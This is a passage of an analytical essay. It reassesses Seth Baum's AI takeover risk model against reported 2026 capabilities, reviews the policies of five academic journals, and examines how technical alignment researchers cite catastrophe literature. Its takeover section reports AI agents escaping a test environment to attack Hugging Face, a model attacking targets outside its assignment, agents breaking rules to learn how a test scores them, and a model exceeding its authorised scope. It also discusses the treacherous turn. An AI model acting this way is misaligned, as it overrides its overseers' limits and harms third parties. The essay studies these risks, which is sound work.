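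**Intelligence amplification.** In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans still supervise the work Claude leads. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original human authors rejected both results. LLMs are therefore not yet doing most of the research that produces new LLMs, which was Baum's condition for much greater concern. However, his description of self-improvement as confined to specific subjects no longer holds.

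**Strategizing.** METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. GPT-4's trouble with reversed sentences is a poor guide to what systems like this can do. However, the tests are mostly software tasks with clear goals, and do not measure how well a model plans against an intelligent opponent.

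Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. This supports Baum's judgement that social manipulation was one of the LLMs' stronger abilities, and weakens his suggestion that fabricated facts might hold them back. But persuading someone to donate is much easier than getting an institution to give up control.

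Baum's distinction between an LLM as a hacking tool and an LLM as an independent attacker mostly no longer holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in an August report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation with the company's security filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Baum said LLMs could not yet carry out such attacks on their own, though these attacks fall far short of seizing the world's infrastructure.

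Baum's judgement about technology research has held up better. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Anthropic says Claude helped discover a new enzyme system, although, according to the New York Times, a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. These are much bigger contributions than Galactica's, but they are not technologies for controlling people, and nothing suggests that the models chose the work to gain power.

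Recent revenue figures undermine Baum's doubts about whether LLMs could earn much. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters had reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue exceeded $65 billion. However, revenue is not profit, and the companies' costs have also risen. Baum's doubt that LLMs could replace human workers altogether still stands, because the economy still depends on people. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

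**Dangerous goals.** The July attack shows that AI agents can break rules to finish a task. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, which is far narrower than a plan to rule the world. But Baum's definition also covers catastrophe as a by-product of some other goal, so a narrow aim is only partly reassuring. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had since shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is still unclear whether LLMs have lasting goals of the kind Baum feared.

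The factors that Baum thought might slow AI progress have not stopped it either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, reported in September that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Deep learning may still reach a limit, but high-quality training text was expected to have run out by now.

### Has Baum's trigger been met?

Taken literally, Baum's condition for considering stronger measures, significant increases in the capabilities that a takeover might need, has been met. He judged the models available when he wrote to be weak at self-improvement, planning and hacking, and all three have since improved significantly by any ordinary standard.

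According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Baum's signs still matter, because they were supposed to appear before systems became that capable. The report suggests that the probability of takeover by a present system is still low, so his main conclusion about current models may remain true even though much of his evidence for it is out of date.

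A better objection is that the incidents happened in tests, some of them under unusual conditions. The British institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and OpenAI's agents were attempting a hacking exercise. People also discovered the July attack and contained it. But Baum's plan depends on somebody noticing the signs in time, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed it.

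Christiano, one of Baum's sources for gradual takeover, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". In The Washington Times (2026), a former Anthropic researcher cites the July attack as a warning shot that has made it more viable for American laboratories to agree to slow down. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

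Baum does not say how strong the response should be. Mandatory inspections, for example, would be more aggressive than monitoring without carrying the risks of air strikes. The evidence from 2026 is a good reason to adopt measures of that kind, and possibly a coordinated pause. It is not a strong reason to bomb data centres, because the danger of nuclear war is as great as it was in 2024.

OpenAI has already done something like the halt Baum gave as an example. In September 2026, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. Baum's halt lasts until the danger is resolved, but he doesn't say how to tell when it is, and OpenAI's version leaves that decision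 to OpenAI.

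## What the journals ask of authors and which AI papers they accepted

Seth Baum studied how AI systems might gain control of the world but not what they would do with it, partly for lack of space. *Risk Analysis*, which published his article, asks for research papers of less than 7,000 words. Rules like this affect what readers learn about AI catastrophe from these journals. They also partly explain why the five journals published surveys, classifications and philosophical arguments on the subject, while experiments on AI systems were published elsewhere.

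### The rules of the five journals

The rules in the table date from 2024 to 2026, so they are newer than most of the papers.

| Journal | Review | Scope | Length | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk Analysis* | Double-blind | Mainly health, safety and environmental risks, with practical applications | Under 7,000 words for research, 3,500 for perspectives | Topics that belong to one discipline, such as financial risk or quality control |
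| *Futures* | Double-blind | How people and societies imagine and use the future | No figure in the journal's public description | Bare models or forecasts, unreflective advocacy, no use of the futures literature |
| *Foresight* | Double-blind, at least two referees | Trends, alternative futures and strategy | 5,000 to 7,000 words | Poor fit with the journal, poor language or quality |
| *Global Policy* | Double-blind | Policy problems that cross borders | 8,000 words for research, 5,000 to 7,000 for policy analysis | No list for journal articles |
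| *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* | Editors' screening, then outside referees | Technology and its effects on society | No figure in the journal's public description | No clear focus on technology; weak theory, method or practical implications |

The word limits differ more than they seem to, because Risk Analysis and Foresight count words differently. Risk Analysis' *Author Guidelines* exclude references, tables and figures from the 7,000 words. Emerald's *Foresight* page includes them, at 280 words per table or figure, so a paper with 60 references and three tables has perhaps 4,500 words left for its argument. Global Policy's *Contribute* page has the most generous limit, and the journal also takes 1,500-word commentaries by policymakers and 1,000-word replies to earlier articles. According to Global Policy, its printed research articles go through double-blind review, while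 one early-career academic or practitioner reads each essay for the website.

AI takeover is an awkward fit for the scope of *Risk Analysis*. The editors especially want applications in which analysis "demonstrably improves" the management of a risk, and nobody can demonstrate that for a disaster that has never happened. They do invite papers on global risks and on hazards to computer-controlled machinery, which may be the closest match. Baum's article appeared in a special issue on AI. For ordinary submissions, according to the journal's *Editorial Staff* page, the main responsibility for the decision lies with area editors, who each handle part of the subject and rely on the referees' reports.

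*Futures* requires authors to show how their work relates to earlier futures research. This is a norm of the field, and the *Journal of Futures Studies*, which is not one of the five, strongly advises authors to cite at least two works from it. A computer scientist with a new forecast of AI risk would therefore have to learn the futures literature before submitting there.

At *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, authors choose one of four "bureaus" to assess their paper: forecasting and modelling, management, impact, or governance and public policy. A survey on when AI will reach certain milestones belongs under forecasting and modelling, and a paper on AI treaties under governance and public policy. But the editors rule out papers on the individual, organisational or societal factors that affect how technology develops. Read literally, this would exclude Bostrom's 2017 question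 of whether openness speeds up AI. It could also exclude the question about funding in the journal's own 2011 survey.

Editors also screen papers before sending them to referees, and *How to publish your research in Technological Forecasting & Social Change* (Phillips, 2019) lists twenty common mistakes that stop a paper at this stage. The AI papers the journal now publishes seem to be mostly about business. A 2026 volume in EconPapers' *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* list opens with a study of how generative AI affects supply chain resilience, though one volume is weak evidence.

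### Six principles for modelling papers

In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* (March 2026), Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues, five members of the journal's editorial board including its editor, set out what they expect of papers that use mathematical models. SJ Beard of CSER, one of the five, led the 2020 review of methods for estimating existential risk. The five use "models" to mean equations that link variables and simulations in which many individuals interact. They are most concerned with models that use large amounts of data to put probabilities on possible futures.

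They give three reasons for caution. Models represent what people already know, so they tend to miss surprises such as the financial crisis of 2007–08. A model can also change the future it describes. In the coronavirus pandemic, scenarios of rapid spread justified strict quarantines, which kept the scenarios from coming true. And governments that want measurable evidence tend to neglect knowledge that nobody can put into a model.

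They ask authors to reflect on six principles:

- Transparency: non-experts can understand the paper, and its authors state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the ways it might mislead.
- Reflexivity: the authors consider how the model frames reality and how its use might change people's behaviour.
- Inclusivity: the authors consider which groups the model leaves out or hides in an average.
- Complexity, but not complicatedness: the model allows for novelty and for effects that emerge from interactions, which doesn't require many parameters.
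- Relevance over precision: a broad picture of possible futures, especially transformative ones, matters more than an exact figure.
- Contribution: the authors explain what the model adds besides a forecast, such as clearer reasoning or a look at alternatives.

Under transparency, the editors single out two assumptions that modellers often leave unstated. One is stationarity, the assumption that a quantity will keep behaving as it has in the past. Anyone who fits a curve to ten years of AI progress and extends it to 2040 assumes this, and a new law or invention could make the assumption false.

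Ergodicity means that a system will pass through all its possible states if it has enough time. Many real systems can't do this, because past events rule out some states. A permanent AI takeover would be an extreme case, because it would rule out any return to human control. Averages hide this kind of irreversible outcome. Suppose a gamble offers a 99% chance of doubling your wealth and a 1% chance of permanent ruin. Its average return is excellent, but someone who takes it every year for a century has only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin.

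Derbyshire and colleagues support their preference for simple models with the case of Google Flu Trends, which tried to predict flu outbreaks from what people searched for online. Google withdrew it around 2015, and a later study found that a model with only two parameters did better.

### How Baum's model and the 2011 survey fare

The principles did not apply to Baum, who published in another journal two years earlier. His equation also contains no data, so it is a borderline case of what the *Futures* editors mean by a model. Still, it comes closer to a risk model than anything else in the main AI papers in the five journals.

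Baum's paper does best on relevance over precision, because he gave no figure, and on contribution, because he listed seven characteristics for regulators to watch. He was also mostly transparent. He left out detail that might help someone build a dangerous system, but he told readers so. A strict editor would have to decide whether an open omission breaks the transparency rule, but it probably shouldn't.

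On reflexivity, he considered whether companies gain from talk of takeover and whether that talk distracts from present harms. The editors would presumably also want to know what happens if readers believe his low estimate for the models of the time. If officials believed it and stopped watching for warning signs, the estimate would have raised the risk.

The model does worst on inclusivity. Its result, R, is one probability for all of humanity, but in Baum's gradual scenario the people whose work companies automate first might lose income and influence long before anyone else. Its simplicity is also less of an advantage than the flu example suggests, because researchers could compare the two-parameter model with real flu cases, and nobody can do that for an AI takeover.

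The 2011 survey of AGI researchers has no equations and in effect relies on the private models of 21 people. One respondent might have assumed that research funding would stay level and another that it would keep growing, but a median date doesn't show these assumptions. Eighteen of them also answered follow-up questions, which makes the survey more transparent, and the reasons they gave are probably a more lasting contribution than the dates.

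The survey does poorly on inclusivity because it did not include the workers whose jobs AGI might eliminate. Reflexivity is also a problem, because publishing a date for AGI can attract investors and rivals, who may then make AGI arrive sooner.

*Futures* might reject the survey today before judging it against the six principles, because the journal does not consider papers that simply set out a forecast. The authors would have to discuss, for example, why people who work on AGI expect it soon and how their predictions affect funding. That could well be a better paper, but readers who only wanted to know what AGI researchers expected in 2009 would have more trouble finding that information.

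The principles are vague enough that two referees could easily disagree about whether a paper is reflexive enough. Authors could also use the principle of relevance over precision as an excuse to leave out a number that a government needs to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Beard's 2020 review gave its best overall ratings to adapting large existing models, while the 2026 editors warn that making a model more complicated usually only makes it more opaque. The two positions are compatible if the large model has already performed well on something measurable, as some climate models have.

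### The kinds of AI paper

The table sorts 19 of the main papers in the five journals, some about AI alone and some about AI as one danger among several.

| Kind | Papers | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Baum and colleagues (2011); Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2020, 2021) | *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* |
| Classification | Liu and colleagues (2018); Avin and colleagues (2018); Turchin and Denkenberger (2018 issue); Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) | *Futures* |
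| Scenario | Baum and 13 co-authors (2019) | *Foresight* |
| Risk model | Baum (2024) | *Risk Analysis* |
| Governance proposal | Bostrom (2017, 2019); Cihon and colleagues (2020) | *Global Policy* |
| Philosophical argument | Ćirković (2015) | *Futures* |
| Philosophical argument | Häggström; Miller; Jebari and Lundborg (all in the 2019 issue) | *Foresight* |
| Record of failures | Yampolskiy (2019) | *Foresight* |
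| Book review | Brundage (2015) | *Futures* |
| Case study of a research project | Aicardi and colleagues (2018) | *Futures* |

The journals mostly published different kinds of paper. All three elicitation papers appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and all three governance papers in *Global Policy*. *Foresight*, which has a category for "conceptual" papers that includes philosophical discussion, published three of the four philosophical arguments. Baum, Bostrom or Gruetzemacher wrote or co-wrote eight of the 19 papers.

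None of these papers reports an experiment on an AI model. The journals don't publish the papers they reject, so readers can't tell whether the editors turned down such work or never received any. It seems more likely that they never received any, because machine learning researchers have their own conferences and 18 of the 19 papers came out by 2022, when few people outside AI labs could test a powerful model.

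Some of the journals' current rules would be a further obstacle. *Futures* excludes papers that simply describe a technology and how to improve it. Emerald bars *Foresight* authors from using generative AI to produce or report results. The rule is meant to make authors responsible for their own work, but read literally it could also apply to a paper that reports how a chatbot behaved in a test. *Risk Analysis* only asks authors to disclose and describe their use of such tools.

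Some experiments would suit *Risk Analysis*. A fault tree for data theft by an AI system needs an estimate of how often monitoring misses an attempt. Researchers could measure this by having a model attempt 1,000 thefts in a simulated company and counting the ones the monitoring missed. Such a paper would meet the journal's demand for practical applications better than Baum's does.

The editors of *Risk Analysis* also want closer links with benefit-cost analysis. None of the 19 papers seems to weigh the cost of an AI safety measure against an estimate of the risk it would remove. Bostrom came closest by estimating the cost of worldwide surveillance, but he had no probability to weigh against it.

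### Guest editors and referees

Twelve of the 19 papers came out in special issues, so guest editors had a large say in what the journals published on AI. Some guest editors also contributed papers to their own issues. Häggström did so in the 2019 issue of *Foresight*, and Baum did so in the 2015 issue of *Futures*, though none of Baum's papers there is mainly about AI.

Academic editors often publish their own papers in issues they edit, and this doesn't show that the papers were weak. But an editor normally knows who wrote each paper and chooses its referees, so someone else has to handle the paper when the editor wrote it. Baum and Tonn write that they evaluated submissions "strictly on intellectual merit". They don't say who handled Baum's own, though Tonn could have.

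Under Emerald's *Special Issue Proposal Form* (2025), guest editors represent the journal and must maintain its quality and follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an international body that advises editors. The form is six years newer than Häggström's issue. The *Futures* editors faced a similar conflict when they published in their own journal in 2026, and they declared that they all sat on its board.

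Anonymous review is hard to achieve in such a small field. *Foresight* authors have to write "previous research has demonstrated" instead of "our previous research has demonstrated", but this only hides their identity if the referee doesn't recognise the argument. Bostrom's paper on openness had been available under his name for about a year before *Global Policy* published it, so any referee who had read it or searched for a sentence from it would have known who wrote it.

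It is harder to tell whether the referees knew much about AI, because they are anonymous for any given paper. *Foresight* does publish a yearly list of its reviewers. The errors the referees missed are some evidence. A careful reader from any field could have spotted the wrong total in Bostrom's 2013 calculation and the mislabelled probability in Baum's 2024 article.

Baum's simplified account of what an LLM's goal might be is a better test of the referees' expertise, because a specialist in language models would probably have asked for a sentence on how developers train chatbots on people's ratings. A philosopher or decision theorist would have been a more useful referee for Häggström's paper than a programmer.

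### Delay

*Futures* accepted Brundage's book review ten months after he submitted it. The 2011 survey and Gruetzemacher's labour survey each reached the journal about two years after respondents answered. Only part of each delay was due to the journal, since authors also need time to analyse and write.

Review can be faster. The *Futures* editors submitted their modelling principles on 17 January 2026, and the journal accepted them nine weeks later, on 22 March, after one revision. But this was their own journal, so other authors should probably not expect the same speed. Emerald aims for a first decision within 60 days, but its journal *Foresight* took 102 days on average in the year to May 2024. A first decision may be a request for major changes, which starts another round of review.

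How much the delay matters depends on the paper. Häggström's argument about goals would have been just as good a year earlier or later. Baum's assessment of what LLMs could do was out of date on several points within about two years, and faster review could not realistically have prevented that. His equation and list of characteristics have lasted better, so it might have made sense to publish those in the journal and keep the evidence on a web page that he could update.

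Preprints remove most of the delay for readers who know where to find them. Gruetzemacher's labour survey and Bostrom's openness paper were both public about a year before their journal versions. Officials who rely on journals would not have seen the preprints.

### The case for review by outsiders

One benefit of journal review by people from other fields is that it makes authors explain themselves, though it is slower than the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers can get comments from specialists within hours. *Risk Analysis* asks for abstracts that a lay reader can understand. *Global Policy* printed a list of policy implications with Bostrom's 2019 article, which gave his critics a plain statement to dispute.

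Referees from other fields can also catch mistakes that specialists share. People who work on AGI may all take an early date for it for granted. A forecasting expert would ask how the authors chose their respondents, and a disaster researcher would ask why the paper leaves out how badly societies respond to a crisis. Liu and colleagues built their paper on the disaster researcher's question.

*Foresight* accepted 18% of submissions across all subjects in the year to May 2024. This rate is weak evidence of how selective the journal was with its 2019 AI papers, which came through guest editors. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, one of the papers in the guest-edited issue, won an Outstanding Paper award in 2020 from Emerald, the journal's publisher.

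Journals can also publish disagreements after peer review. In the *Futures* exchange over probabilities, Baum and Beard's group each had to state their position in a form that people could cite. *Global Policy* has a 1,000-word format for such replies, which leaves little room to dispute an 8,000-word article.

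## How far technical alignment researchers have used this work

Editors and referees decided which papers on AI catastrophe the five journals printed, but they had no say in whether people who train and test AI models would use them. "Use" can mean several things:

- citation, where a researcher lists a paper as a source;
- a borrowed concept, where a researcher works with an idea from the paper, with or without naming it;
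- changed practice, where a laboratory runs a different experiment or adopts a different procedure because of the paper.

Citations are easy to count but can mean very little, because an author may cite a paper for a single phrase. Borrowed concepts are harder to trace, since people often encounter the same idea through several sources. Changes in how researchers work matter most, and usually only the people involved can say what prompted them.

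### Four reference lists

The table below covers every reference in four influential texts on alignment and AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, described possible AI accidents as problems that researchers could study with experiments. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revised and extended that agenda for machine learning (ML) researchers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that common training methods could produce systems that seek power and are hard to recognise as misaligned. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations and AI systems that escape human control.

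| Text | References | Papers from the five journals | Lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 170 | None | Yes |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | 210 | Bostrom (2019), *Global Policy* | No |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | about 170 | Bostrom (2013), *Global Policy* | Yes |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 147 | None | No |

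Only two of the roughly 700 entries in the lists come from the five journals. Bostrom wrote both, and they appeared in *Global Policy*.

This is a small, hand-picked sample, and the texts are not independent. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman helped write both the 2016 and 2021 texts, and Dan Hendrycks was the first author of both the 2021 and 2023 ones. But all four explain to a wide audience why AI safety matters, so one would expect them to cite papers on catastrophe. An ordinary experimental paper would probably cite even fewer.

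Only three of the 19 main papers from the five journals had appeared by 2016, so it means little that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites none of them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also cites none, which is more significant because it covers the same subject and 18 of the papers had appeared by June 2023, when it was released.

Even the papers that cite this work may not rely on it much. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites Bostrom's 2013 article once, for the claim that AI systems with the wrong goals would be an existential threat if they gained control of the main sources of power. It also cites a paper by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for that claim, so its argument would be the same without Bostrom's article.

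### The same authors, cited for other work

Several people who published in the five journals appear in these reference lists, but for work they published elsewhere. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, published a *Foresight* article about AI failures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites an earlier journal article of his and a conference paper on containing advanced AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites his workshop paper on how AI could become dangerous.

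Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh all wrote for the special issues of *Futures*. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* cites none of those papers, but it does cite two long reports that the three wrote with many others, including people at AI companies. The 2018 report, which Amodei co-wrote, covers the malicious use of AI, and the 2020 report covers how developers could let outsiders verify their safety claims. Neither was published in any of the five journals, and both were free to read from the start.

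*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Frey and Osborne's 2013 working paper on jobs at risk from automation, which *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published in 2017. A search for the journal's name would miss this citation, so the count of two is slightly too low as a measure of influence. However, the citation came before the journal published the paper, so it is hardly evidence of the journal's own influence.

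*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues and a 2022 survey from AI Impacts for expert opinion on AI timelines. Both had far more respondents than the 2011 survey of AGI researchers, so preferring them was reasonable.

### Concepts that appear without the papers

A footnote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes risk as the prevalence of a hazard multiplied by exposure to it and by the harm it does. Three years earlier, Liu, Lauta and Maas had published a very similar formula in *Futures*, multiplying hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

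The footnote uses a wet floor as its example. A fan that dries the floor reduces the hazard, a warning sign reduces exposure, and a young person is less vulnerable to a fall than an old one. The footnote sorts AI research the same way. Alignment reduces a system's inherent hazards, monitoring reduces people's exposure to its faults, and robustness makes systems less vulnerable to unusual events.

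The ML researchers probably did not take the formula from *Futures*. It is standard in disaster research, their footnote cites no source, and Liu and colleagues are not among the paper's 210 references. The ML researchers also used it for a different purpose, to organise a list of technical projects, while Liu and colleagues used it to argue that ordinary problems could add up to the end of civilisation.

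Machine learning researchers also took risk concepts from engineering. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), all with Hendrycks as first author, cite the same 1984 handbook on safety in buying military aircraft. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also adapts its four categories of risk from the United States Department of Defense, replacing the department's category for personnel with one for ML systems.

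The idea that permanence makes a catastrophe especially bad has spread more widely. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* scores the importance of research problems from one to three. A problem gets one point if progress on it reduces the risk of catastrophes, two if it directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three if it directly reduces the risk of more plausible permanent catastrophes. Permanence is also central to Bostrom's 2013 article, but the only work of his that the paper cites is his 2019 article, which is mainly about disasters that civilisation might survive.

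*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists nothing by Bostrom in its references, but it devotes several paragraphs and a short story to his idea of the treacherous turn. It compares a system that behaves well only under observation to Volkswagen's cars, whose software cut emissions only during laboratory tests. By 2023 the phrase "treacherous turn" was apparently common enough to use without citing him, and citation counts do not measure this kind of influence.

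The same text makes a similar argument to Liu and colleagues. In one of its examples, competition leads a company to spend less on security, one of its AI systems leaks, and the leak makes malicious use more likely. The text concludes that people who want to prevent existential catastrophe should not ignore ongoing harms, because these can push society towards disaster. This conclusion draws on Jens Rasmussen's 1996 paper about industrial safety and Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis about the far future.

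Häggström's 2019 paper in *Foresight* is the clearest missed opportunity. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites Omohundro's 2008 paper, Bostrom's 2012 paper and a later mathematical treatment of power-seeking, but not Häggström's objections to the theory these works share. His point that human motives are messy was directly relevant to a paper about systems that learn goals during training.

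*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* raises a similar issue, suggesting that a system which repeatedly gains from having more power might start to want power for its own sake. Häggström had also questioned the line between final and instrumental goals. He and the ML researchers could each see the problem independently, but reading him might have saved them some work.

### Little sign of changed practice

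Bostrom's 2017 article on openness may be the best candidate for a direct effect on practice. AI safety researchers were discussing it before *Global Policy* published it, and leading companies have since become more reluctant to release their most capable models. But they also had commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, gave up its purely non-profit structure in 2019 to attract capital, and a company that has to repay investors has an obvious motive to keep its methods secret. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends limiting access to the most dangerous systems, but on this subject it cites a 2019 preprint about how to release language models and a 2022 preprint about controlled access to them, not Bostrom's article.

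*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also resembles Bostrom's work in its preference for protective technology, advising researchers to work on computer security tools that are "clearly defensive". The paper includes his 2019 article in its reference list but does not cite it in the passage on security, where the reason given is that automation may give attackers the upper hand. Someone worried about hacking could easily have reached the same advice without reading Bostrom.

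The capabilities that Baum says a takeover might need are similar to the dangerous abilities that companies now test for. He cannot have started this practice, because *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a preprint on such tests, came out in 2023, a year before his article. He may have persuaded some regulators to take the tests more seriously, but there is no evidence either way.

### Governance and risk management

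Researchers who work on policy and risk assessment have taken more from the study of global catastrophe, though again mostly not through the five journals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps by which an AI system could cause a catastrophe. It cites Turchin and Denkenberger's "Classification of global catastrophic risks connected with artificial intelligence". Their colour scale appeared in *Futures*, but they published the classification in *AI & Society*. Jehn and colleagues said that AI papers on catastrophe mostly go to that journal, and this citation is some evidence that readers look for them there.

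The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided, has a section on resilience that could almost have come from the 2018 issue of *Futures*. It groups protective measures by what they do. For a cyberattack that uses AI, the groups might look like this:

- Resist: require more than a password to log in.
- Absorb: isolate infected systems while backup equipment keeps critical services running.
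- Recover: rebuild the damaged computers from copies stored offline.
- Adapt: make companies report attacks so that others can learn from them.

Avin and colleagues recommended "digital resilience" for similar reasons, and Liu and colleagues wanted governments to reduce society's vulnerability as well as the hazard. But the section credits "disaster risk reduction, climate, health, and enterprise" research for the general idea, so it may share a source with the *Futures* papers without depending on them. It also gives the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

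Funders have started to support resilience, a direction the *Futures* papers favoured, although there is no evidence that the papers caused this. According to the report, the UK AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that protect societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience. The report also finds little evidence that resilience measures work against risks from AI. Readers of *Risk Analysis* are better prepared to test these measures than most alignment researchers are.

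The technical texts also rely on reports when they discuss governance. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* both cite Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance, which FHI published itself. Neither cites Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Global Policy* article on whether one institution or many should govern AI.

### What larger counts can measure

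Bibliometric studies, which analyse large sets of publications statistically, cover far more papers than four reference lists, but none of those available directly measures how far technical alignment researchers have used this work. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that research on AI safety had grown significantly since 2015. This timing is consistent with the idea that *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, brought people into the field, but machine learning also progressed rapidly in the same period and would have drawn in researchers anyway.

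The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that safety made up only 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so researchers read each other's work on safety. The figures do not show which outside fields they read.

In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that researchers at the big AI companies mostly wrote with each other and that a small number of people with several affiliations connected the rest of the field. They chose the papers themselves and asked readers to check the selection, so the map depends partly on their judgement. They also considered a citation analysis but could not find a sensible way to do one in a field that publishes so many posts and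 preprints. A commenter pointed out that about 5,000 papers had cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone.

Researchers at CSER instead listed the work on catastrophe itself. Baum had compiled a bibliography of 115 entries by hand in 2011 and asked readers to email him anything he had missed. In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2019) wanted a "living bibliography" that could keep up with a growing literature. *Futures* published their paper in its February 2020 issue.

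Keyword searches produced a large pool of publications for the bibliography, and 51 participants judged the relevance of 10,001 of them. A neural network then assessed new publications, and participants checked its choices. The bibliography was meant to grow every month and was free to use. CSER counted a risk as catastrophic if it would cause at least about 10 million deaths, and as existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A publication had to be about a risk of that size, but it did not have to use either term.

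In one setting, according to CSER's *Machine Learning* page, the program marked 1,278 publications as relevant, of which about 307 probably were, a precision of 24%. Participants can remove the irrelevant ones, but they cannot recover relevant papers that the keywords or the program missed. Shackelford and colleagues acknowledged that several problems remained before anyone could use such methods in a full systematic review.

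The bibliography is useful for finding papers from the five journals. Its curated list includes Bostrom's 2019 article and a 2009 paper by Tonn in *Futures*. But it is a poor guide to technical alignment, because a paper on making an AI system more honest is not about a global catastrophe, even if its authors hope to prevent one. The site has mentioned a separate AI bibliography only as "to be announced". The bibliography also doesn't track who used the publications it lists, so it can't show how much researchers have used them.

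### Why technical researchers cite so little of it

Paywalls probably don't fully explain why technical alignment researchers have cited so little of this work. Jehn and colleagues complained about the paywall at *Futures*. Bostrom offers free copies of both of the cited articles on his website, which fits the explanation. But Gruetzemacher's surveys and Turchin and Denkenberger's scale were also available as preprints, and they went uncited. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also cites a study of chief risk officers from the *Journal of Operations Management* and an article from *Medical Hypotheses* about a possible case of biological warfare among the ancient Hittites. Researchers who found those papers could surely have obtained one on existential risk.

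*An Anthology of Global Risk*, which is free to download, has since reprinted Beard and colleagues' review of probability methods and the paper on the living bibliography. If paywalls were the main obstacle, technical alignment researchers should now start to cite these two papers more.

Publication delay explains even less. The journal took nearly eleven months to accept Shackelford and colleagues' paper, and a preprint would have been quicker. But the *Futures* and *Foresight* papers of 2018 and 2019 had been out for about four years when *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* appeared. Delay could matter for papers about particular models, such as Baum's.

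The lack of experiments does not seem to prevent citation either, because these texts cite plenty of work that has none. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites *Superintelligence* and a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites several speculative stories about how AI could take over. But the lack of experiments probably does limit how much the work changes research practice. A laboratory can rerun an experiment or adopt a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems), but it is much less obvious how it should use a classification of catastrophes.

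Reading habits explain more of the gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites five Alignment Forum posts and one article from the five journals combined. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls governance work essential but focuses on experimental research because its authors "expect most readers are technical ML researchers". Personal connections probably matter too. The CSER researchers whose work reached technical alignment researchers had written it with people at AI companies, as one would expect if a few well-connected people hold the field together.

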